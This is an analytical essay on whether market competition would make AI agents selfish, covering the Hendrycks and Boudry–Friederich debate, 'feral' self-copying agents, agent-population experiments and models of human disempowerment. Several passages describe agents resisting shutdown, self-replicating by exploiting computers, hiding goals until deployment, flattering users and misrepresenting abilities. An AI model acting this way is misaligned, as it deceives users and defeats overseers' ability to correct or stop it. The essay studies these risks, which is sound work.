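If thousands of firms replace clerks with AI agents, and every month keep whichever agents earn them the most, competition will affect what the agents are like as well as who has a job. Hendrycks thinks this competition would make the agents selfish. His critics answer that people have bred dogs under strong selection for thousands of years and made them tamer.

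### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that AI agents would meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They would vary, because an army, an advertising firm and a person who wants a secretary would each adapt a general model to their own needs. New agents would resemble old ones, because developers copy and adjust existing systems, and reuse designs and data that worked before even when they train a system from scratch. Some agents would also spread faster than others, because customers would buy more of them and competitors would imitate them. Web browsers already change in this way, although their traits spread by copying rather than biological reproduction. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer became slow and failed to work with many sites. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser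 that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

None of this makes an agent selfish. That step depends on the rules owners give their agents. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first one has, plus some more. If A is the set of lawful plans, and B contains those plans and the unlawful ones too, then

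highest profit in B ≥ highest profit in A

The second agent might obey the law nearly all the time and break it only on the rare occasions when doing so is profitable. But the firm that owns it would grow a little faster, other firms would copy the agent, and after enough rounds of copying, most agents would have weak constraints.

The inequality leaves out how other people react to an agent's reputation. If banks refused to deal with agents that were free to commit fraud, the looser rule would cost money, and the stricter agent could earn more. Hendrycks partly allows for this, since the agents in his story take the risk only when the fines don't exceed the profits, so large enough fines and good enough detection would remove their reason to take it.

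He expects competition to weaken supervision as well. An advertising firm might begin by checking everything its agent writes. After a year without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the firm tells the agent to plan whole campaigns by itself and gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. Rivals that keep checking have higher costs. Agents that are hard to switch off would also tend to last longer, whether or not anyone intended it. Once agents design their own successors, perhaps within minutes, people would have little influence over what the next generation is like.

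"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others, whether or not the agent has bad intentions. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs makes their mother ready to mate sooner, so the genes behind the behaviour spread, even though the lion has no plan to spread them. By this definition, Hendrycks says, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish. The definition is so broad that it might also cover a self-service checkout. His prediction that influential agents will deceive people and seek power is a much stronger claim, and evidence that agents are selfish in this broad sense does little to support it.

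### Why evolved kindness might leave people out

Evolution sometimes produces altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for altruism and argues that none would make AI agents kind to humans.

Animals and people sometimes help others because they expect help in return, or because a good reputation brings help from someone else. He thinks these motives would protect humans only while they had something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Comparative advantage gives some reason to think humans would always have something to offer, but an hour of work worth twenty cents gives an agent little reason to treat anyone well. Agents would gain much more from a good reputation with each other than with humans.

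Kinship would be worse than useless. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping a relative spreads if

r × b > c

where r is how closely related the two are, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is one half, so helping spreads when it does the sibling more than twice as much good as it costs. Between an AI agent and a human r is close to zero, and almost no benefit would be large enough. Between two exact copies of an agent it is one, so selection would favour any help worth more than it costs. Agents could evolve to be devoted to each other and indifferent to people. Hendrycks remarks that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

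Some biologists also explain altruism by competition between groups, since a tribe whose members make sacrifices for each other can defeat a tribe of cheats. This kind of selection would benefit humans only if mixed groups of humans and agents did better than groups of agents alone. Competition between groups can also make life worse for outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but attack outsiders without mercy.

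The last possibility is that intelligent agents would work out that they should be good. This assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that the true morality is good for humans, and that agents would act on what they know. An AI that became convinced it should maximise pleasure, for example, might decide to replace people with something that used less space and energy. Hendrycks accepts that all three assumptions might be true but thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on them. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only about half.

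### Selection by breeders

Dogs are friendly to people because people decide which dogs breed, a reason that none of these explanations covers. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this fact in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that selective breeding meets them too, and that the inference from selection to selfishness holds only for natural selection. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it is decisive for which traits result.

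To explain how selection can be more or less Darwinian, they use an idea that Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately traits pass to offspring and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical animal evolution sits in one corner of the space. Slime moulds, empires and most computer viruses sit further out, because each lacks something that animals have, such as clear generations or a source of new variants. Boudry and Friederich think AI would be a long way from the typical case:

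| Dimension | Typical animal evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but probably deliberate changes by designers to a large extent |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From parents | From any earlier or rival system |
| What decides survival | Conditions that nobody planned | Choices by developers, buyers and regulators |

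Inheritance matters because natural selection builds complex traits by favouring some lines of descent over others. If every firm borrows its rivals' best ideas, those lines mix and become harder for selection to act on. This is the weaker part of the reply, because firms can copy bad traits too. A firm that sees a rival profit from looser constraints can adopt them the next day, without waiting for its own agents to evolve them.

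Boudry and Friederich consider the table's last row the most important difference. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or prevented them from breeding, and this intense selection produced meek, obedient dogs. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition because most choose their own mates. AI systems clearly meet it, since people decide what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other chatbots in the wild. Developers also usually try to remove any sign of deceit or hunger for power.

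Domesticated agents can still be dangerous. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. If the reply is right, people can expect less harm from the agents themselves, but an obedient agent could still undercut human workers.

A clever agent might work out what its designers want and behave well until it is deployed. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already have selfish goals to hide, so selection can't have given it those goals. For selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last without the designers noticing and correcting it. Their argument is about where selfish goals come from, and they admit it would be little comfort if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe by another route.

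But agents can also become misleading without any hidden goal. Hendrycks notes that people who train AI systems reward the answers they believe are right, which encourages the systems to tell users what they want to hear. If customers can't tell good advice from advice that sounds good, a slightly more flattering agent will sell slightly better each year. The designers may see nothing to correct because their customers are pleased.

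Boudry and Friederich also doubt that highly intelligent AIs would leave their own development to blind selection when they could plan it. This seems right for a single system. But when many AIs compete, the population can change in ways that none of them chose, even if each plans carefully, just as firms with business plans still go bankrupt.

### When the breeders compete

The humans who breed AI systems compete in a market, so a firm may release a product it would rather have tested for another year. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to costly settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy.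 Nuclear energy now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even counting accidents, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards.

Both industries had strict regulators, so neither shows what competition does by itself. Air travel is also an unusually favourable case because crashes kill the customers and are widely reported. Markets have a worse record where the harm falls on people other than the customers, as with pollution, or takes decades to appear, as with cigarettes.

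Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons AI could be harder to regulate than reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause damage in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand modern AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing anything about genes. Breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as potatoes that turned poisonous, but could still choose which plants to keep.

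Their reassurance applies only while humans control how AI systems are copied. If the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect roughly the same result as Hendrycks, with agents that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. It could happen by accident or deliberately. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines an army breeding the ultimate soldier by walling in millions of robots and letting them fight for control of the factory that makes more of them.

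### How close are feral agents?

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that such agents may be closer than most people think. Their abstract, excerpted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. The two scenarios correspond almost exactly to domestication and going feral.

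The three authors draw their evidence about ecosystems from decades of experiments with evolving software. One of the best known is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without being given a goal. Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them. The parasites were short programs that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They were far too simple to want anything, which supports the three authors' claim that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it reached human intelligence. Similarly, a rabies virus has no brain but can change how a dog behaves. Tierra's programs, though, could copy themselves because the experimenter built a sealed world for that purpose. Such experiments show what tends to happen once software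 can copy itself without restriction, but they provide little evidence about how likely people are to allow that.

The three authors think some current research is moving in that direction. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Better versions also become better at writing the next one. Boudry classes the system as breeding because scores on two sets of programming problems, both chosen by humans, largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. That seems correct, but the humans choose the problems rather than the individual agents, so a trait that the problems don't measure can change without anyone checking it.

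AI could also pick up new abilities faster than animals do. Bacteria can acquire useful genes from other bacteria without waiting for the right mutation. According to Stuff, the PNAS authors think a language model could similarly predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Boudry and Friederich treat such sideways inheritance as a reason to expect less Darwinian evolution, but if the PNAS authors are right, it would make evolving agents more dangerous.

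The PNAS paper also argues that the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers bred cows for milk and beets for sugar, and neither trait helps a cow or a beet escape. AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans keep control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill can grow for decades without producing a wish to escape. But if such a wish arose in some other way, control could still become harder, because skill at software and persuasion might help an AI get out of a computer, while skill at chess does not.

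They add that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and a platform might choose the versions that hold people's attention or get past filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry answers that thousands of unconnected people also bred medieval crops and dogs, and that breeders' different aims make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds a harmful system, he blames that person, as one would blame a tobacco company for designing an addictive cigarette. Boudry thus concedes that harmful agents could spread under domestication and denies only that they would be pursuing interests of their own, a distinction that may not matter much to the people they harm.

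Both sides agree that feral agents would be hard to eliminate. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect method of deleting AI agents would likewise leave the ones best at avoiding it. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But parasites usually depend on their hosts, whereas a feral agent that could obtain computers and electricity by itself would not depend on people. He notes as an exception that our own ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, though he thinks feral agents would face competitors much smarter than mammoths. One reader of his essay suggested that feral AI might stay friendly, as feral dogs keep much of the friendliness that breeders gave their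 ancestors. That would help for a while, but agents with very short generations could lose such traits much faster than dogs do.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of these objections in PNAS in July 2026, as a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the three authors had overstated how close it was.

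In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that governments should act before the danger is certain because the possible damage includes the collapse of society. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They wrote that this copying did not result from evolution but could allow evolution outside human control to begin.

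Their best argument is about breeding itself. Developers of very complex systems can test only how a system behaves, and such tests easily miss rare disasters. If an agent completes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 perfect tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and copies of the agent that together did a million jobs a day could fail 300 times a day.

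Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years. The parallel has limits, because a flaw in an agent is repeated in every copy, while a badly bred dog can attack only one person at a time. He is more persuasive when he argues that delaying a life-saving technology also does harm, citing the opposition to Golden Rice, a crop designed to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency. An argument for caution therefore has to compare the risks of delaying with the risks of going ahead, which the three authors' short reply doesn't do.

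Boudry also denies that today's AI systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. Moths that fool predators by looking like something dangerous leave more offspring. A language model, he says, gains nothing from a false answer, because its future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He is right about any single conversation but less clearly right about a product line, since a company that sees customers return to a flattering model has a reason to make the next model resemble it.

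In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask how anyone would know that the line between breeding and an ecosystem had been crossed. They want measurable thresholds, and they want assessors to examine the whole system around a model, not only the model. A well-behaved model could still become part of an evolving population if the software around it kept copying and altering the instructions it ran on.

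### Experiments with populations of agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built such a population on purpose. In each of 25 rounds, they gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

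One kind of market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no such fine but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. At the start, the two were about equally harsh. Agents got 37 per cent of the problems right and wrote about 310 tokens each, so the average agent lost roughly 215 units a round in the first market and 210 in the second, which would bankrupt it in five rounds. For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without money, in which two agents left at random each round and new prompts came from randomly chosen parents. They repeated each version ten times.

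| Version | Correct answers, first round to last | Tokens per agent, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though the rules did not penalize correct answers. Agents solve arithmetic more reliably when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

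The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they never learned how the market paid them and could not have schemed. The experiment is therefore a clear case of a harmful trait building up over generations in agents that had no selfish goals to start with. It also fits the idea of domestication, since the researchers controlled all the copying and got what they rewarded, which was the wrong thing. A customer who checked the sums would not have kept paying for them, but many customers can't check the work they buy.

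The results come from one model and one kind of problem, after a pilot in which Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some of the settings. The agents became useless rather than dangerous. Without selection, accuracy seemed to rise. That change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If so, selection in the second market overcame this tendency within 25 rounds.

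Pilgrim and colleagues also describe other experiments, which give mixed results. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, agents played a game in which they could donate to one another, and the more successful half survived to advise the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The same selection rule had opposite effects on different models, so competition does not always lead to selfishness. In a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each attempt. They began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. El and Zou reported in 2025 that training models to win an audience's approval also made harmful behaviour more common. These last two studies show that competitive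 rewards can encourage dishonesty, but they don't show how it would spread, because neither bred a population.

### Who controls copying, and what buyers reward

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict catastrophe from AI to produce a mathematical model instead of a verbal argument. He was talking about AI risk in general, but the demand seems especially fair here, because biologists have had formal models of selection for a century. Hendrycks refers to one of their standard tools, the Price equation. It gives the change in the average value of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

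change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here w is an individual's fitness, w̄ is the average fitness and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the effect of changes that arise in copying, which the version of the market experiment without selection was designed to detect. The equation only accounts for change, so predicting that agents will become selfish requires separate evidence that selfish agents leave more copies.

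A very simple model makes the missing information visible. Suppose strict agents keep a steady number of copies. Agents with looser rules earn more, so each round they gain a fraction g of extra copies, but people discover and withdraw a fraction d of them. The number of looser agents is then multiplied each round by

(1 + g) × (1 − d)

If g is 5 per cent and d is 2 per cent, the number of these agents grows by 2.9 per cent a round. Starting at one in ten thousand, they would make up half the population after about 320 rounds. If people catch 10 per cent of them each round instead, their number halves about every 12 rounds. Hendrycks expects something like the first case, while Boudry and Friederich expect something like the second. Nobody has measured g or d for real agents, so Cowen's challenge has not been met.

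The value of d depends mainly on who controls copying. When a developer finds a fault in a model it sells, it can withdraw that model and train the fault out of the next one. If agents copy themselves, people have to find every copy, and the copies they miss are the ones best at hiding. The same effort would then catch fewer agents each round, and d would fall.

The value of g depends on what buyers reward. A passenger who chooses a safe airline protects herself, and her choice pushes the industry toward safety, which most people would want. But a company that buys an agent to handle complaints may do better with one that misleads its customers. If so, it will keep that agent and order more of them, even though people control every copy, unless the customers find out or the law makes the deception expensive.

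## Whether humans could keep their numbers and property after falling behind

Someone whose work is worth twenty cents an hour can still live well if she owns enough. People and their institutions own nearly everything today, so a fall in wages would not by itself make humanity poor. What happens afterwards depends on whether people can keep what they own and how fast agents acquire property.

Agents that are outcompeted may lose what they have, or they may keep it while their share of the total shrinks. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers both outcomes for "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and spend resources on activities they value for their own sake, while their rivals devote everything to growth. Humans competing with AI agents could face either outcome.

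### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all wealth and their wealth grows at 3 per cent a year, while agents own 1 per cent and theirs grows at 10 per cent. If H and A are the starting amounts, and g and r are the growth rates (compounded continuously), then after t years

human share = 1 / (1 + (A/H) × e^((r − g)t))

The shares are equal when t = ln(H/A)/(r − g), which here is ln(99)/0.07, or about 66 years. By then human wealth has grown about sevenfold.

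| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 66 | 7 times | 50% |
| 100 | 20 times | 8% |
| 150 | 90 times | 0.3% |

In this example, the human share falls even though nobody takes anything from humans. The growth rates could differ even if agents were no better at investing than people, because people spend money on themselves. If both groups earn 10 per cent on their wealth, but humans spend 7 per cent of theirs each year and agents reinvest everything, the result is the same as in the table above. Humans could keep their 99 per cent share only by spending nothing, and then they would get no use from their wealth.

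A smaller share does matter for goods in limited supply. Robin Hanson's example, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, is property with a sea view. If its price rises in line with total wealth, then after 150 years it costs about 33,000 times as much, while human families are on average 90 times richer (assuming the number of families stays the same). A family that could once buy a house by the sea could then afford less than a three-hundredth of one. Hanson notes that the problem is smaller when the richer group wants different things. Agents that want deserts for their solar panels would compete with people less than agents that want the beach. If they want farmland, the rising rents that worried Barnett could make food unaffordable, and people would then lose some of what they already have.

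Bostrom thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if the slower-growing group never lost anything. Agents devoted to growth would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use, and he compares this to a fire. His judgement depends on the growing agents doing nothing worthwhile with those resources. It also concerns good lives that would never exist, rather than harm to anyone.

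### When there is no room left to grow

Growth at 10 per cent a year can't continue forever. Bostrom notes that even if a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow only polynomially, whereas a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially and would soon catch up with the supply. After that, one group can grow only by using resources that another group needs.

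Ecologists describe two species that share limited resources with a pair of equations known as the Lotka–Volterra competition model. Let N be the number of humans and M the number of agents, both in billions. Suppose the Earth could support 8 billion humans if there were no agents, and 100 billion agents if there were no humans. Ecologists call these limits carrying capacities. Then

growth of N = pN × (1 − (N + aM)/8)

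growth of M = qM × (1 − (M + bN)/100)

Here p and q are the rates at which the two populations would grow with unlimited room. The number a is how much of one human's resources each agent takes, and b is how many agents each human displaces. Let b be 1.

The populations stop changing when N + aM = 8 and M + N = 100, which gives

N = (8 − 100a)/(1 − a)

If each agent uses 5% of the resources a human uses, about 3.2 billion humans survive alongside 96.8 billion agents. If each agent uses 10%, a full population of agents uses enough resources to support 10 billion humans, which is more than the Earth has, so humans die out.

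Both populations can survive only if each can recover from small numbers when the other is at its limit. Humans can do this if 100a is less than 8, so a must be below 0.08. Agents can do it if 8b is less than 100, so b must be below 12.5. If humans and agents lived on exactly the same resources, b would equal 1/a, and a would have to be both below and above 0.08. Because that is impossible, one population would disappear, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. Whether both survive therefore depends heavily on how much their resources overlap.

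The growth rates p and q don't appear in these conditions. Agents that could copy themselves in minutes would reach the final balance much sooner, but the balance would be the same. Human survival depends on how much the agents take altogether.

Humans could keep that amount low by occupying a separate niche. If agents ran on sunlight collected in space while people lived off farmland, *a* would be close to zero and nearly 8 billion people would remain. People would also be protected by a refuge, which is a place or resource that agents cannot take however numerous they become. If a refuge could feed 2 billion people by itself, at least that many would survive whatever happened elsewhere. Agents might even raise the number of people the Earth can support. If they improved farming enough to bring *a* down to −0.05, the human population would settle at about 12.4 billion.

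The human population in this model stops growing because people are so short of resources that births only just replace deaths, so surviving does not mean living well. In reality, though, couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Human numbers could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to agents, and a falling population would be weak evidence that agents were crowding people out.

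Something like competitive exclusion has already happened between groups of humans. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farmers displaced hunter-gatherers over thousands of years. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The hunter-gatherers lost because there were fewer of them, and their defeat doesn't show that their lives were worse or worth less. Those who took up farming survived but lost most of their old way of life.

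One escape Assadi considers is a strong defensive advantage. If territory were much easier to defend than to attack, a community could ignore its more efficient neighbours and live as it liked. But neighbours with a thousand times its resources might attack successfully even at very unfavourable odds.

Bostrom also suggests that the less efficient side might survive because intelligent agents, unlike plants and animals, can form alliances. He doubts that a war over resources would divide neatly between agents devoted to growth and "eudaemonic" agents devoted to the good life. Coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in exchange for permanent protection. He suggests that advanced agents might make such promises binding by scanning one another's minds and controlling one another's motives. Humans may be poor candidates for such a deal unless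 these methods also work on biological brains, and they would also need something to offer the coalition.

### Whether the law would protect human owners

Hanson thinks people should rely mainly on law. In *Prefer Law to Values* he compares living among highly capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she cares mainly about whether the locals will respect her property. They don't have to share her values. He argues that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a vast and rich world.

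Those savings could start small. Hanson observes that interest rates have long been high and that typical wages are far above subsistence. At a return of 3 per cent a year above inflation, $10,000 left invested for a century grows to about $200,000, which can then provide $6,000 a year without reducing the capital. This helps only families who have $10,000 to put aside, and only if courts keep recognising the claim for the whole century.

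Whether humans could keep their property depends partly on what agents would gain by stealing it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the calculation that a powerful creature would seem to profit from taking a human's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the human might produce with it. Once human work is worth only cents an hour, almost nothing but the cost of stealing protects the property.

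Agents would have some reason to keep property hard to seize. An agent that is rich today may be obsolete in ten years, and could then be robbed itself if the law allowed the efficient to rob the inefficient. Agents would also gain little by robbing humans. In the example above, humans own about 0.3 per cent of all wealth after 150 years, and seizing all of it would add no more to agents' wealth than ten days of ordinary growth.

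Neither reason is entirely reassuring. An agent that steals may keep the proceeds for itself, even if agents as a whole gain very little. If growth has stopped, agents can no longer gain from ten days' growth instead, and human land may look more attractive. A group can also respect property among its own members without respecting other people's. British settlers in Australia had a working system of property law and still took Aboriginal land.

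The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes conflict likely because it leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1, while a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Attacking yields 4 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it isn't, so both attack and each gets 1. Salib and Goldstein would change these values by giving AIs some of the private rights that companies already have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. Agents with investments and customers would lose a great deal in a war.

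But those rights would also make it easier for agents to get rich. The agents in the first example could start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth only because the law let them own it. Property rights for AIs might therefore help humans keep what they have, but they would also make the human share of the world's wealth more likely to shrink.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that property rights would protect the less efficient. More powerful agents might steal openly, through a coup or a long series of small assaults, or subtly, by persuading governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. The weaker side could steal too, but he expects most of the wealth taken to go to the more productive side. Even gradual losses could outpace growth. If theft and biased laws took 4 per cent of human wealth every year, 3 per cent growth would become a 1 per cent decline, and human wealth would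 halve about every 69 years. Bostrom adds that even perfect enforcement would protect only property that already has an owner. Most of the universe has no owner, and the fastest-growing agents would probably claim it first.

Ownership also takes some skill to maintain. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by Millidge, argues against the idea that humanity could live as rentiers, who contribute little or nothing to the economy but collect most of its surplus because they own its capital. One difficulty is that rapid technological change makes it hard to own a representative slice of the economy. An investor who held shares in every large company in 2020 could still own no part of a new company that took over their business in 2035, particularly if that company never sold shares to the public. An honest AI adviser could help her, but it could not buy shares that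 their owners wanted to keep.

Secure property rights would not guarantee that most people owned anything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors eventually owning galaxies. In the past, they say, owners earned less on each addition to their capital as it piled up, because there were too few workers to use it. Machines that run without workers would remove that limit. If two families started with equal wealth, and one's grew at 5 per cent a year and the other's at 3 per cent, the first would be about 50 times richer after 200 years.

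Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, his reply to that essay, that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. A forecast about who will own galaxies must assume that courts will still honour shares long after their owners have stopped being useful to anyone.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how that assumption could fail without a war or any AI system plotting to seize power. It argues that institutions treat people decently partly because they need them, whatever the intentions of the people in charge. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, and enough public consent to avoid strikes and revolts. If machines became better and cheaper at almost everything people do for institutions, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

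In the economy, agents would first replace workers, then take over decisions about what to produce and buy. The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear along with them. In an automated economy it could survive, because production would no longer depend on its members' work. AI systems would also supply more and more of the art, conversation and companionship that shape what people want.

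Politicians might begin by asking AI systems which laws to pass, then ask for drafts, and finally for explanations of what existing law means. Officials could come to regard human judgement as a delay or a security risk. The result, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, would be an effective bureaucracy without any working means of democratic participation.

Kulveit and his colleagues think losses in one area would lead to losses in the others. A government that no longer relied on taxing wages would have less reason to resist companies that replaced their workers. Those companies could spend some of their profits persuading the public that the change was progress, and people who believed that would not vote to reverse it.

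*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) works out a similar process for one person and an AI adviser. In simplified form, the model is

next step = (1 − ε) × (what she would do alone) + ε × (what the adviser directs)

The two parts are probabilities, so if ε is 0.9 she follows the adviser nine times out of ten. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. Because it is usually right, she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route herself. Her goals haven't changed, but ε has grown. An adviser that wanted influence could use some of what it had to make her rely on it more. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another road. It therefore can't show whether good advice makes people more capable on balance.

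*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, also distinguishes taking advice from losing control. Deferring to an AI is a problem when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. One person could defer in this way without affecting society. But if teams of people and AI systems outcompeted human-only teams while doing work that departed from the people's values, more and more of the economy would run on values that the people in it don't hold.

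*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that humans could be permanently disempowered and still be numerous and prosperous. It defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, with no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, a parliament that follows its AI advisers every day is still in charge if it could dismiss them tomorrow. It would have only formal authority if nobody knew how to run the power grid or the courts without them.

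### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts much of this for ordinary citizens but doubts that it would happen to everyone. Wages may disappear, he says, but the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If agents do earn wages, rapid copying could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest. He sees no reason for competition to turn agents into owners, since a person can stay competitive by letting an AI invest her money unsupervised while she still owns it. He also doubts that culture would turn against people while they had the money to pay for it, because people would copy those who were visibly flourishing.

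Defenders of the argument reply that people may not control the money they own on paper. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has practically no say in how it collects or spends the money. Defenders also think that consumers' tastes come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what the richest customers want. And people whose labour is worth nothing, and who live entirely on investments or state payments, are more exposed than workers, who can still earn a living if they lose their savings.

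The comparison with kings helps the defenders less than it seems to, because English monarchs did not lose their power slowly and painlessly. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and James II fled when William of Orange invaded. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to the ones who refused. If this is the right precedent, disempowerment would involve open conflict that people could see coming. But the monarchy has kept its palaces for centuries since, so a group can lose nearly all its influence and remain very rich.

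Davidson mainly asks how competition could disempower the people at the top. If a few dozen people ran the leading governments and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, they would have every reason to cooperate and would be few enough to bring together. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group, unless the AI systems fail to serve their owners faithfully. His rough personal estimate is that disempowerment of all humans without such a failure is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI. Most of humanity would still lose its influence under either of those outcomes.

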